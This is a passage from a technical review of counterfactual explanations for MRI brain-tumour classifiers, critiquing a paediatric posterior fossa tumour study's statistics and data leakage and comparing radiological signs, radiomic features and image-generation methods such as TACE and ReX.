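The real children's measurements show the same links. Across the 112 children in the companion study, ADC had a correlation of −0.68 with diffusion-weighted brightness and 0.87 with T2 brightness. The astrocytoma counterfactual happens to follow the link between ADC and T2 brightness but breaks the one between ADC and diffusion-weighted brightness.

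### The tests of similarity to real tumours

Tanyel and colleagues compared their generated tumours with real ones, one measurement at a time. For each change of tumour type, such as medulloblastoma to ependymoma, they took the three measurements that the search changed most often. They compared the generated ependymomas with the 11 real ones using Welch's t-test, which tests whether two groups have different averages. They interpreted a high p-value as a sign that the generated tumours "sufficiently resemble" the real ones.

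A high p-value is commonly mistaken for evidence that two groups are alike. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups had the same average. A low value is evidence of a difference, but a high value can mean either that the groups are alike or that there are too few patients to tell. Suppose the average of some measurement differed by half a standard deviation between generated and real ependymomas, with the same spread in both groups. A comparison of 125 generated tumours with 11 real ones would then give a p-value below 0.05 only about 30% of the time.

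The test also treats the five copies of each child as independent patients, which tends to make the p-values too low. An equivalence test, like the one Duenweg and colleagues used to compare scanners, would be better. The researchers would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and then have to show that the real difference is smaller, counting each child once.

The results are not good even by the authors' own standard. In their table, 23 of the 36 comparisons between real tumours and tumours generated from a different type have a p-value below 0.05.

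| Type the search was aiming for | Comparisons with p below 0.05 | Measurements with no significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Medulloblastoma | 6 of 9 | FLAIR and FLAIR ratio (from ependymoma); ADC ratio (from astrocytoma) |
| Ependymoma | 5 of 9 | ADC ratio (from medulloblastoma); T2 and contrast-enhanced T1 (from astrocytoma); diffusion-weighted ratio (from glioma) |
| Pilocytic astrocytoma | 4 of 9 | T2 (from medulloblastoma); T2 and T2 ratio (from ependymoma); contrast-enhanced T1 and its ratio (from glioma) |
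| Brainstem glioma | 8 of 9 | Diffusion-weighted ratio (from ependymoma) |

Thirteen of the 36 comparisons remain significant after a strict (Bonferroni) correction for low p-values that could arise by chance. To turn a medulloblastoma into an ependymoma, the search changed FLAIR brightness most often, and the altered values differ from those in real ependymomas (p = 0.006).

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's text. Tanyel and colleagues write that, apart from the step from astrocytoma to medulloblastoma, "no significant differences were observed in other tumor transitions". The two p-values they quote there, 0.04763 and 0.0307, do not appear in the table. They may come from another test described in the methods, which compares each counterfactual with the child it started from. A lack of difference in that test would mean that the search had changed little, but would not show whether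 the result looks like the target tumour.

Both tests also check each measurement separately, so they can't detect impossible combinations. A FLAIR brightness of 648 may be normal for a medulloblastoma, and so may a FLAIR ratio of 1.341 in a child with darker normal tissue, but this child can't have both.

### Training a classifier on the generated tumours

If the counterfactuals were good stand-ins for real patients, adding them to the training data should help a classifier diagnose real children. Tanyel and colleagues tried this in three experiments:

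| Experiment | Training set | Test set | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47 real | 39 real | 71.28% |
| Generated ependymomas added | 56 real, 9 generated | 30 real, 5 generated | 83.34% |
| Generated ependymomas, astrocytomas and gliomas added | 84 real, 42 generated | 28 real, 14 generated | 84.85% |
| No real ependymomas in training | 68 real, 56 generated | 44 real | 72.04% |

The large gains appear only in the two experiments that put generated tumours in the test set. Generated tumours are easy to classify because, by definition, a logistic regression has already given each counterfactual the target label. Another logistic regression, trained on many of the same children, will probably give it the same label. The test set may also contain one copy of a child's data while the training set contains another.

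Researchers often create synthetic cases of a rare class, which is harmless if they use only the training data. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured the effect of a related mistake, which is to create them from all the data before the split. Across 15 radiomics datasets, this raised the AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) by up to 0.34 compared with using only the training data. On random data, where no model can beat chance, it produced AUCs of up to 0.90. The synthetic cases came from standard methods, mostly ones that blend neighbouring patients, so the numbers don't carry over directly to counterfactuals. But the inflation was larger when one class was rarer, and ependymoma is the rarest class here.

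On real children alone, the score was 0.76 points higher than the baseline, which had a standard deviation of 5.62 points across splits. The reported recall of 72.73% corresponds to 32 correct diagnoses out of 44.

More encouragingly, the classifier recognised 5 of the 11 real ependymomas without having seen a real one in training, whereas guessing among four types would find about three. The exact 95% interval is 17% to 77%, however, so the result is also compatible with guessing. There was probably some leakage as well, because the generated ependymomas came from a search against an earlier classifier trained on real ependymomas, probably including those in this test set.

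### Keeping linked measurements together

The ratio problem can be fixed without a new method. The search would change only the six tumour values, and the software would recalculate each ratio before passing the list to the classifier. Every counterfactual would then have the right ratios, and the search would cover six values instead of twelve. Diffusion needs one more measurement, the brightness at $b=0$ ($S_0$). The study recorded these images, but $S_0$ is not among the classifier's 18 inputs. With it, the software could calculate the diffusion-weighted brightness from ADC. Alternatively, the classifier could leave out that brightness and keep ADC, which transfers better between scanners.

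DiCE itself offers less help. Mothilal and colleagues warn that changing features independently can produce impossible people, such as someone who gains a degree and gets younger. Users can lock features or set a permitted range for each one, and Mothilal and colleagues also propose discarding counterfactuals that break known causal rules. But ranges can't express a ratio, and the filter would discard nearly every counterfactual here, because a random search will almost never hit the one ratio that matches a new brightness.

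A more general approach is to build the links into the search. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2025), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, penalise any altered value that departs from what its linked values predict. The links can be linear or conditional, and either experts or the data can supply them. Both relations in the childhood study become linear after taking logarithms:

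$$\ln r=\ln t-\ln n,\qquad \ln S_b=\ln S_0-b\cdot\mathrm{ADC}$$

so an expert could write them down exactly. On 140 public datasets, Bobek and colleagues' method scored significantly better on plausibility than the methods they compared it with, including DiCE, though DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied. The measure of plausibility was the same kind of penalty that their method minimises, which gives it a head start.

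In *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints*, Afrabandpey and Spranger (2022) tested a similar idea with human judges. They asked four data scientists for rules such as "more education means higher age" and made DiCE reject any step that broke them. Participants ranked the resulting counterfactuals as significantly more feasible than those from plain DiCE. The cases concerned income and credit, which most people can judge from experience. Such rules constrain only the direction of change. They would stop T1 brightness from rising while its ratio falls, but they would still allow FLAIR to halve while its ratio falls by 1%.

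### Staying near real patients

Other methods try to keep counterfactuals in regions with plenty of real cases. This would rule out extreme values, but it can miss broken relationships between measurements. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) tested ten existing methods and a new one on data about people's income, with the rules that nobody gets younger and that more education requires more age. The random-search version of DiCE, probably the one used in the childhood tumour study, followed the rules in only about 12% of cases. Yet by a standard measure of isolation, its counterfactuals were as close to their neighbours as ordinary data points, with no outliers. The new method, which builds the rules into its training, followed them in 75% to 83% of cases. Results depended heavily on the data, and on another census dataset DiCE's rate was about 90%.

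Markou and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of people, and 86 children are too few for a method like theirs. That is also too few for *RealAC* (Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2025), which needs no expert rules. It estimates how strongly each pair of features depends on each other and is designed to preserve that dependence in the counterfactuals. If two measurements had ten bins each, there would be 100 possible combinations and only 86 children. The method also preserves dependence across a group of cases, so it would not guarantee the right ratio for any one child.

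With so few patients, it may be better to show a real one. The search could return the most similar child with a confirmed medulloblastoma, whose ratios and diffusion values would be right because a scanner measured them. Bobek and colleagues found that a method that picks existing cases sometimes beat theirs on plausibility. But nearly every measurement would differ between the two children, so the explanation would no longer be one or two changes, and there are only 11 ependymomas to choose from.

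Adapting real cases has drawbacks too. Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, took typical electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from real patients, aligned them with the new patient's heartbeat and copied over the parts that mattered most to the classifier. Their counterfactuals still changed 78% of the signal. Overall, 81.3% got the intended label, but this ranged from 98.9% for heart attacks to only 13.2% for thickened heart muscle. Staying realistic may therefore leave some diagnoses with hardly any working explanations.

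### Causal models

The model that Judea Pearl's calculation needs would go further, because its equations would change all the linked measurements together. For example, denser packing of cells would both lower ADC and raise the diffusion-weighted signal. The classifier might still not give the altered measurements the intended label, so someone would have to check.

The evidence from brain MRI concerns ageing and Alzheimer's disease, not tumours, and the models generate whole images. In *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference (2026)*, a model asked to enlarge the fluid-filled ventricles by a set volume produced 82.1% of the requested change, against 46.8% for a comparison method. In one test in *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation (2025)*, a request to change only the volume of the parietal lobe also enlarged the frontal lobe. These models learned from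 a large public collection of scans, whereas a causal model of posterior fossa tumours would have to learn how ependymoma changes six kinds of image from only 11 children.

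## Whether influential features match the signs radiologists use

A counterfactual can describe a possible patient and still mean little to a radiologist. To turn the example child's ependymoma into a medulloblastoma, the search lowers FLAIR brightness and raises contrast-enhanced T1 brightness. A radiologist who suspects a medulloblastoma looks mainly for a rounded mass in the midline and little movement of water within it, and the counterfactual includes neither sign.

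### The signs of the four childhood tumours

According to the German review *Pediatric posterior fossa tumors*, age, location and diffusion are central to telling these tumours apart. The signs and ADC values in the table come from Jaju, Yeom and Ryan (2022), in *MR Imaging of Pediatric Brain Tumors*. The ratios come from Phuttharak, Wannasarnmetha and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion MRI in Evaluation of Pediatric Posterior Fossa Tumors*, who studied 90 patients and divided each tumour's ADC by the ADC of normal cerebellar white matter.

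| Tumour | Accepted signs | Typical ADC (10⁻³ mm²/s) | ADC ratio: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medulloblastoma | Rounded, fairly well-defined mass, classically in the midline; restricted diffusion | Usually below 1; reported means 0.5–0.7 | 0.91 (0.64–1.45) |
| Ependymoma | Soft mass around the fourth ventricle that squeezes out through its openings; calcium in about half | About 1.1 | 1.30 (0.86–1.87) |
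| Pilocytic astrocytoma | Cyst with a brightly enhancing nodule, classically in a cerebellar hemisphere | 1.7–1.8 in the solid part | 2.11 (1.24–2.77) |
| Brainstem glioma | Ill-defined swelling of the pons that engulfs the basilar artery; usually no enhancement at diagnosis | Less restricted than medulloblastoma | 1.57 (0.97–2.14) |

"Restricted diffusion" means that water moves little, which gives a low apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC). This sign separates medulloblastoma from pilocytic astrocytoma almost perfectly. With a cut-off ratio of 1.17, Phuttharak and colleagues correctly classified 23 of 24 medulloblastomas and all 13 astrocytomas. The sign is less reliable for separating medulloblastoma from ependymoma, where their cut-off of 0.995 correctly classified 19 of 24 medulloblastomas and 9 of 11 ependymomas.

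Other studies put the tumours in the same order but differ on how much their ADC values overlap. In *Classification of paediatric brain tumours by diffusion weighted imaging and machine learning*, the mean ADC was 0.87 for medulloblastoma and 1.13 for ependymoma, and a cut-off of 0.984 correctly classified 48 of 55 medulloblastomas and 21 of 26 ependymomas. The astrocytomas also overlapped with the ependymomas. In *Diffusion differences between pilocytic astrocytomas and grade II ependymomas*, these two types overlapped only between 1.175 and 1.219. *Clinical applications of diffusion weighted imaging in neuroradiology* reports suggested limits of below 0.9 for medulloblastoma and above 1.4 for pilocytic astrocytoma. The example child's value, 1.009, falls between these limits, where ADC alone can't settle the diagnosis.

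Textbook signs can also be wrong. *MRI characteristics of intracranial masses in the paediatric population of KwaZulu-Natal* repeats a common rule that ependymoma typically extends into the foramina of Luschka and Magendie, the outlets of the fourth ventricle, and that medulloblastoma usually doesn't. In *Conventional MRI‐Based Semantic Features for Differentiation of Pediatric Medulloblastoma and Ependymoma*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in 295 children with fourth-ventricle tumours from six hospitals. The tumour extended into the foramen of Luschka in 59% of medulloblastomas (108 of 184) and 51% of ependymomas (57 of 111), and the difference was not significant in either of the study's two patient groups. Downward growth into the spinal canal did distinguish them, occurring in 30% of medulloblastomas and 71% of ependymomas.

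So when a feature disagrees with a textbook sign, the sign may be what's wrong. The distinction is also hard to make in practice. In the same study, three junior radiologists working without help were right in 63% to 66% of the children from the hospitals reserved for testing, only slightly better than the 62% they would have got by calling every tumour a medulloblastoma.

### Which signs the 18 numbers can express

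Of the three things that the German review considers central, the 18 numbers that Tanyel and colleagues gave their classifier include only diffusion.

| Sign | What the 18 numbers contain |
|---|---|
| Restricted or free diffusion | ADC and its ratio, which express it directly |
| Enhancement | Average brightness after contrast, without the pattern |
| Fluid-like brightness on T2 | An average, which can mix cyst and solid tumour |
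| Cyst with an enhancing nodule | Nothing |
| Position in the pons, fourth ventricle or cerebellar hemisphere | Nothing |
| Growth through the ventricle's outlets or into the spinal canal | Nothing |
| Blurred margin or engulfed artery | Nothing |
| The child's age | Nothing |

Averaging can hide the most recognisable sign in the list. For example, the area a radiologist outlines in an astrocytoma might be half dark cyst, with a contrast-enhanced T1 brightness of 400, and half bright nodule, with a brightness of 1384. The average is 892, the same as for the example child's ependymoma. A radiologist would see the difference between the two images, but the classifier can't tell them apart by this number.

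An explanation may leave out a radiological sign even when the data include it. The child's ADC is slightly high for a medulloblastoma, and the ADC ratio of 1.771 is above that of any medulloblastoma in the Thai series by Phuttharak and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies chose their normal tissue and measured the tumours differently. A radiologist asked what would have to change for this to look like a medulloblastoma would probably start with lower ADC, but the counterfactual doesn't change ADC.

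The other counterfactuals for this child fit the signs better. For brainstem glioma, the contrast-enhanced T1 ratio falls below 1, so the tumour goes from brighter than normal tissue to darker, as expected for a tumour that usually doesn't enhance. For pilocytic astrocytoma, ADC rises to 2, which is high but within the published range of 1.175 to 2.269. The search used no radiological knowledge, so these changes are some evidence that the classifier has learned real features of these tumours.

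However, the clinical literature isn't a fully independent check. *The Role of Apparent Diffusion Coefficient* (Pham and Nguyen, 2020) compared ADC in 22 medulloblastomas and 10 brainstem gliomas. Nguyen worked at Children's Hospital 02 in Ho Chi Minh City, where the counterfactual study got its ethical approval, and is an author of its companion study. Some children may well be in both the ADC study and the counterfactual study.

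### Astrocytoma and brainstem glioma

The limits of the feature set matter most for distinguishing pilocytic astrocytomas from brainstem gliomas, which radiologists can often do at a glance. A pilocytic astrocytoma is classically a cyst with a nodule in one side of the cerebellum, and a typical brainstem glioma is a diffuse swelling of the pons. According to Jaju and colleagues, doctors historically diagnosed the pontine tumours from imaging alone because their location and appearance are characteristic.

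Most of the difference between the two tumours is lost in the measurements. Tanyel and colleagues describe the tumours' distributions as "nearly identical, with no distinct features", though they also name contrast-enhanced T1 and the T2 ratio as the measurements that best separate them. The ADC ratios in the Thai series also overlap heavily, with both tumours covering the range from 1.24 to 2.14.

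DiCE still returns counterfactuals for this pair because a classifier always has a decision boundary. For a child with an astrocytoma, it might return one in which a lower T2 ratio changes the prediction to brainstem glioma. A radiologist would say that the tumour would have to be in the pons, which no change to the 18 numbers can express.

The labels are also partly circular, because the specialists who diagnosed the brainstem gliomas without a biopsy would have seen where each tumour was. The classifier therefore has to reproduce a label that depends partly on location without receiving the location. Better counterfactuals won't fix this, but adding the tumour's position as a feature might, and the explanation could then include it. The search would have to keep that position fixed when looking for changes within one place, since moving a tumour from the cerebellum to the pons is not a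 small change.

### Visual signs and texture measures in adult glioma

Radiologists who study adult gliomas have a standard vocabulary called VASARI, a list of about 24 to 30 visual features, depending on the version, that a reader scores on an ordinary set of MRI images. The features include the tumour's location, how strongly it enhances, the proportions of enhancing and dead tissue, the thickness of the enhancing margin, and the amount of surrounding swelling.

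A newer sign, the T2-FLAIR mismatch, compares two sequences. The tumour looks evenly bright on T2 but mostly dark on FLAIR, apart from a bright rim. This points strongly to an astrocytoma with a mutation in an IDH gene and without the chromosome loss (1p/19q codeletion) typical of oligodendrogliomas, though many such astrocytomas don't show the sign.

In radiomics, software computes hundreds or thousands of features, and an algorithm keeps the ones that predict best. Shi, Jiang and colleagues, in *Radiomics-based machine learning for glioma grade classification* (2025), extracted 1,197 features from each of 905 patients' tumours and kept 14 to separate grade II gliomas from grades III and IV. Ten came from wavelet filters, three came from a Laplacian of Gaussian filter, and one described shape. The AUC was 0.897 on held-out patients from the training source and 0.834 and 0.880 on patients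 from two other hospitals.

The study explained the model with SHAP scores, not counterfactuals, but a counterfactual for this classifier would have to alter the same 14 features. The most important feature, with an average SHAP score of 1.066 against 0.235 for the second, is the root mean square of the image after a Laplacian of Gaussian filter with a width of 5 mm. The filter smooths the image and measures how much each point differs from its surroundings, and the root mean square summarises how strong those differences are across the tumour.

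The classifier has no access to much of what radiologists would look for. It uses only contrast-enhanced T1 images, so it can't detect a T2-FLAIR mismatch or directly measure the swelling that FLAIR shows. It also doesn't receive the tumour's location. Its features could capture the extent of enhancement and dead tissue, which are part of the VASARI list, but under names such as "large area high grey level emphasis".

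Shi and colleagues write that their model beats conventional reading, with an accuracy of 82% to 94% against 55% to 77%. The second range comes from earlier publications and refers especially to telling grade II from grade III, which is harder than the model's task of telling grade II from grades III and IV together. Their tables also give different counts of grade IV tumours, 398 in one and 643 in another. If the second count is right, 437 of the 482 patients in the largest test group had high-grade tumours, and labelling everyone high-grade would have been 91% accurate. This imbalance does not inflate AUC in the same way, so the model probably does carry information about grade, but the comparison is weak evidence that it outperforms radiologists.

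### Why nobody can check a wavelet value by eye

The third most important feature in the glioma model is a wavelet feature called LLH large area high grey level emphasis. Computing it takes several steps:

1. The software smooths the scan along two axes and takes differences between neighbouring points along the third. The result is a new image that shows where brightness changes in one direction.
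2. It sorts the values in this new image into numbered bins.
3. It groups touching points in the same bin into zones.
4. For each zone, it multiplies the square of the bin number $g$ by the square of the number of points $s$, and it averages the results over all $N$ zones:

$$\text{LAHGLE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{zones}} g^2 s^2$$

Take a single zone of 100 points in bin 10. Its value is $10^2 \times 100^2$, or 1,000,000. Now let a strip of ten points across the middle slip into bin 9, which may take only a tiny change in brightness. The zone splits into two of 45 points with the strip between them, and the value becomes

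$$\frac{2\,(10^2\times 45^2)+9^2\times 10^2}{3}=137{,}700$$

It has dropped by 86%. One split would matter less in a real tumour, which has many zones, but the example shows the kind of detail the feature responds to.

If a counterfactual halved this value, a radiologist would not know what to look for, because the feature describes an image they don't see and many different arrangements of zones give the same number. It would also be hard to judge whether the new value was realistic, whereas anyone with some training can judge whether a tumour could be rounder.

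There are at least three possible reasons why an influential feature might not look like a clinical sign. It may be standing in for a known sign, it may reflect the scanner or the tumour's size, or it may carry information that nobody has named yet. The feature's name isn't enough to tell which reason applies, and the evidence for each is uneven.

### Features that stand in for a known sign

The clearest case is the childhood tumours. Earlier radiomics work found that medulloblastomas have higher sphericity than ependymomas, but computing sphericity requires someone to outline the whole tumour. Han and colleagues instead divided the tumour's width, and its depth from front to back, by its height. In the children used to develop their model, the ratio of width to height averaged 0.98 in medulloblastomas and 0.76 in ependymomas. They attribute this to medulloblastoma being firm and expanding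 evenly, while the softer ependymoma moulds itself to the ventricle and grows taller. They had no tissue specimens to test this.

Translating sphericity into the two ratios makes a counterfactual much easier to use. "Sphericity would have to rise" becomes "the tumour would have to be about as wide as it is tall", which a radiologist can check with three measurements. The study did not compute sphericity and the ratios on the same tumours, so their equivalence is unproven. The two ratios together gave an AUC of 0.796 in children from hospitals not used for training. A model that combined them with four visible signs, such as bleeding in the tumour, reached 0.915. This is one of the few recent attempts to replace a radiomic feature with something clinicians already measure, but it covers only one feature and one pair of tumour types.

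The top glioma feature may also be a proxy for the bright enhancing rim that high-grade gliomas often have around a dark, dead centre. A filter that responds to contrast at a scale of about a centimetre should respond strongly to such a rim. Shi and colleagues instead relate the feature to metabolic activity and cell growth. They could have tested either interpretation by asking radiologists to score rim thickness and dead tissue in the same patients, then checking how well the scores predicted the feature.

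### Features that reflect the scanner or the tumour's size

Size can masquerade as texture. Consider an evenly bright ball against an even background, which has no internal texture at all. If its radius $R$ and the distance $r$ from its centre are measured in filter widths of 5 mm, the filter's output inside it is

$$L(r)=\frac{h}{r}\Big[\varphi(r+R)\,(1+R^2+Rr)-\varphi(r-R)\,(1+R^2-Rr)\Big]$$

where $h$ is the difference in brightness and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The root mean square over the ball is about $0.48h$ for a ball 2 cm across and $0.30h$ for one 4 cm across. The "texture" value falls by almost 40% although the tissue is the same. A counterfactual that raised this feature might therefore be describing a smaller tumour, a brighter one, or one with an enhancing rim.

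Scanner effects are better documented for plain brightness, as in the comparison by Duenweg and colleagues. Texture features are computed from brightness, so they can be affected too. Shi and colleagues rescaled every scan to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which removes a uniform shift or stretch in brightness but not differences in how strongly a scanner's settings separate one tissue from another.

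Even scans from a single scanner may not have comparable values. In the childhood study, Tanyel and colleagues used two contrast agents, Gadovist and Dotarem, which do not brighten tissue equally at the same dose. They don't report which children received which agent. If one agent was used more often for one tumour type, some of the influence of contrast-enhanced T1 could come from the agent rather than the tumour.

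The usual safeguard is to measure features twice and discard those that don't repeat. Shi and colleagues selected features that differed between grades and weren't too similar to one another, but they had no step to reject features that change when a patient is scanned again. Two radiologists did outline the same 100 tumours, with an agreement score above 0.90 out of 1. Han and colleagues tested their visible signs more directly by having two readers score every case again after two months. Agreement was between 0.91 and 0.98 for the diameter ratios and at least 0.82 for the other signs. But these scores compare readings of the same scan, not repeated scans, so they can't rule out scanner effects.

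### Features that carry information nobody has named

Sometimes the set of signs radiologists use needs to change. In the same 295 children, 72 of the 184 medulloblastomas and none of the ependymomas showed what Han and colleagues call the sea anemone sign, a pattern of enhancement that resembles the animal's tentacles, sometimes with a central trunk. They don't know what causes it. They also believe they were the first to use diameter ratios to separate these tumours, although radiologists could have measured these ratios by hand for decades.

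Both findings suggest that an unfamiliar feature deserves a closer look before anyone dismisses it. In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) hold as a principle that an explanation that conflicts with what doctors know can still be acceptable if it truthfully reflects the model, because it may expose a flaw or reveal a new pattern.

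It is harder to show that texture features add new information. The glioma model's results at two other hospitals are evidence that it learned more than the quirks of its training data. However, tumour size and ring-like enhancement would also carry over to other hospitals, so the model may have learned these known signs rather than new ones. A stronger test would first predict grade from VASARI scores and tumour volume, and then add the texture features. If the prediction improved on patients from another hospital, the features would contain information that radiologists don't yet record. If it didn't, a counterfactual might as well use the VASARI terms.

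### The right sequence as well as the right place

A tumour can look unremarkable on one MRI sequence and alarming on another, so an explanation that marks the right spot on the wrong sequence may still mislead. Jin, Li and Hamarneh, in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), surveyed six neurosurgeons about heat maps for a glioma-grading model. One surgeon reported spending 90% of the reading time on contrast-enhanced T1 and 2% on each of the other sequences. In another comment, a surgeon scored a heat map 75 out of 100 because it outlined the tumour well on FLAIR but should have prioritised contrast-enhanced T1.

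The researchers concluded from such comments that an explanation should prioritise the sequences that mattered to the model and locate the relevant features within each. Under the guidelines, the model's priorities need not match the doctor's, but the features it points to should not stray too far from clinical knowledge.

They combined the requirements in a score called modality-specific feature importance:

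$$\text{MSFI}=\frac{\sum_m \phi_m\,p_m}{\sum_m \phi_m}$$

Here $p_m$ is the share of the heat map's total weight on sequence $m$ that falls inside the tumour, and $\phi_m$ is how much the model depends on that sequence. Blanking out sequences in every combination and recording how accuracy changes gives $\phi_m$. Suppose $\phi_m$ is 0.1 for T1, 0.5 for contrast-enhanced T1, 0 for T2 and 0.4 for FLAIR. A heat map that puts 50%, 20%, 90% and 80% of its weight inside the tumour on these four sequences scores 0.47. If the shares for contrast-enhanced T1 and FLAIR were swapped, it would score 0.53. The 90% on T2 doesn't affect either score because the model doesn't use that sequence.

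Jin and colleagues showed why the sequence matters by training a model on images of artificial tumours. The tumour's shape on contrast-enhanced T1 always matched the label, while its shape on FLAIR matched in 70% of cases. The model relied entirely on contrast-enhanced T1. It was 99% accurate when only that sequence showed the right shape and 0% accurate when only FLAIR did. A heat map marking the tumour on FLAIR would therefore have looked convincing but misrepresented what the model used. None of the 16 heat-map methods they tested scored above 0.5 on average, and three couldn't show which sequence mattered because they produced one map for all the sequences.

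For real patients, the researchers used the same tumour outline for every sequence, so a heat map gets a full score for highlighting any part of the tumour, whether or not that part shows the feature the model used. In their guidelines, Jin and colleagues also found that heat maps puzzled neurosurgeons even when the highlighted area made sense to them, because a map shows where to look but not what is abnormal there.

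A feature-based counterfactual such as "darker on FLAIR" names a sequence and describes a change, but it doesn't say where in the tumour the change would be. A counterfactual image could show the sequence, the change and its location, as long as it alters the sequences that the classifier really used. Researchers can test this by restoring the patient's original FLAIR image, keeping the altered contrast-enhanced T1 image, and checking whether the classifier still gives the new label. If it does, the change on FLAIR was not needed for the new label, even if it looks like a clinical sign.

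## Tests of altered MRI images

An altered scan can show features that a list of 18 numbers can't, such as a cyst, a blurred margin or growth into the spinal canal. But it is much harder to make, because nobody can check millions of altered values and rule out the impossible ones. Researchers have tried three approaches, and they disagree about whether the altered scan should look real.

### Translating a scan into another class

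The most common way to alter the scans uses a generative model, a neural network that learns from many scans how to produce new ones. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and training improves both. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step. Given a noisy version of a patient's scan and a different label, it can remove the noise to produce a scan that fits the new label.

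Before-and-after pairs would make the training easier, but no hospital has two scans of the same patient at the same moment, one with a tumour and one without. Many methods get round this with cycle consistency. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Diffusion Model for Counterfactual Image Generation*, trained a diffusion model on 21,051 brain scans to change a person's apparent age or sex. The model converts a scan to the new age and then back again, and the training penalises any difference between the start and the finish:

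$$\ell_{\text{cycle}}=\big\|\,z_0-\hat z_0\big(\hat z_0(z_t,t,c'),\,t,\,c\big)\big\|$$

Here $z_0$ is a compressed version of the scan, and $z_t$ is that compressed version after $t$ steps of added noise. The person's real age and sex are $c$, and the altered ones are $c'$. The inner $\hat z_0$ is the model's counterfactual, and the outer one is its reconstruction of the original from that counterfactual. If the model rearranged the folds of the cortex when making the counterfactual, they would be hard to restore, so the penalty favours small, reversible changes.

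When Huang and colleagues altered a 79-year-old woman's MRI scan to make her brain look 60 years younger, the ventricles shrank and the cortex looked thicker, as expected in a younger brain. For the altered scans, a separate network that estimates age from scans gave ages that differed from the requested ages by 7.9 years on average, compared with 9.7 years for a diffusion model without the cycle step. The same network is off by 2.2 years on real scans.

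The model learns what older brains look like from labels that researchers supplied, without using a tumour classifier. To explain a classifier, researchers must include it in the procedure, for example by training the generator on the classifier's outputs, and then check that the classifier's label has changed.

### Editing only the tumour region

A generator that redraws the whole scan tends to change more than the tumour. According to *TACE*, an established method called StylEx also altered the colours, internal structure and orientation of the brain. TACE is designed to confine the change. An encoder converts the scan into 20 "blobs", each with a position and a style, from which a GAN can draw an image. The software adjusts the blobs until the drawn image matches the scan, pixel by pixel and in the classifier's internal features. It then changes the blobs to move the image towards the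 other class, a step taken from OCTET, a method for street scenes in self-driving research. Finally, it finds the blob that changed most and generates the counterfactual by adjusting only that blob and the ones that overlap it.

So the "tumour region" is the area the search changed most, and no radiologist outlined it. The GAN has also redrawn the rest of the brain, so the image is not strictly the patient's own anatomy. A useful control would be to run the redrawn scan through the classifier before the search changes it, since redrawing alone may change some labels.

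The brain MRI test used a classifier that distinguished normal scans from scans showing meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain, with 88% accuracy. The last column shows LPIPS, a measure of visual difference between images, where lower values mean greater similarity.

| Method | Counterfactuals that changed the label | Average LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|
| StylEx | 42.67% | 0.33 |
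| OCTET | 94.66% | 0.26 |
| TACE | 84.49% | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract reports a 98.02% increase in success for brain tumours relative to StylEx's 42.67%, which is a gap of 42 percentage points. Compared with OCTET, which can edit the whole image, TACE halves the visual difference but has a success rate ten percentage points lower.

Restricting the edit may make the search harder. But the classifier may also depend on something outside the tumour, which TACE can't change, and the data make this plausible. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) audited a later release of the same public collection, which combines several older datasets. One source supplied 87% of the tumour-free training images and 98% of the tumour-free test images, while most tumour images came from other sources. A classifier trained on such images can label many of them correctly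 by recognising the source from its brightness, contrast or cropping.

If TACE's classifier relied on colour or orientation, some of StylEx's changes to them were faithful to the classifier, even though the TACE paper counts them as errors. Edits confined to one region would then have hidden that reliance. The high success rate of these edits suggests that the classifier responds mostly to local changes, but the experiment can't show whether StylEx's generator produced poor images or the classifier had learned the wrong features.

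### Moving pixels towards values the classifier already accepts

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using one black box to explain another, and their method has no generator. It starts from a scan that the classifier labels "no tumour", a result that most explanation tools struggle to explain. Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) point out in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* that existing tools, such as heat maps, can't highlight a tumour that isn't there. A counterfactual can show what would have to be in the scan for the classifier to label it as a tumour.

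1. A tool called ReX goes through the training images that the classifier labels as tumours. It blacks out parts of each image in many combinations and looks for a minimal set of pixels that still gives "tumour" when everything else is black. This is a sufficient explanation. A complete explanation must also pass the reverse test, in which blacking out only those pixels removes the label.
2. For a new scan labelled "no tumour", the software finds the most similar tumour image and collects the brightness values of the pixels in its explanation.
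3. It places a small rectangle on the new scan, centred where the explanation lay in the tumour image.
4. It moves every pixel inside the rectangle a step towards the nearest of the collected values and runs the classifier again.
5. If the label hasn't changed, the steps get larger. If the image drifts too far from the original, the software tries a bigger rectangle.
6. Once the label changes, an optional smoothing step softens the rectangle's edges.

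The procedure involves no randomness, so the same scan always gives the same counterfactual, and a user can trace each change back to a particular tumour image. The user can also choose which part of the scan to change. In one example, the classifier had missed a real tumour, and a clinician could place the rectangle over it to see how small a change would have been enough for the classifier to detect it.

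Without such guidance, the location comes from another patient. A rectangle in the left frontal lobe means only that the most similar tumour image had its evidence there. The method also transfers brightness values without their arrangement, so the altered patch need not have the shape or texture of a tumour. And in the published algorithm the smoothing comes after the last check, so the final image should go through the classifier once more. (The success measure in the experiment is defined on the generated image, which should catch any label that smoothing has changed back.)

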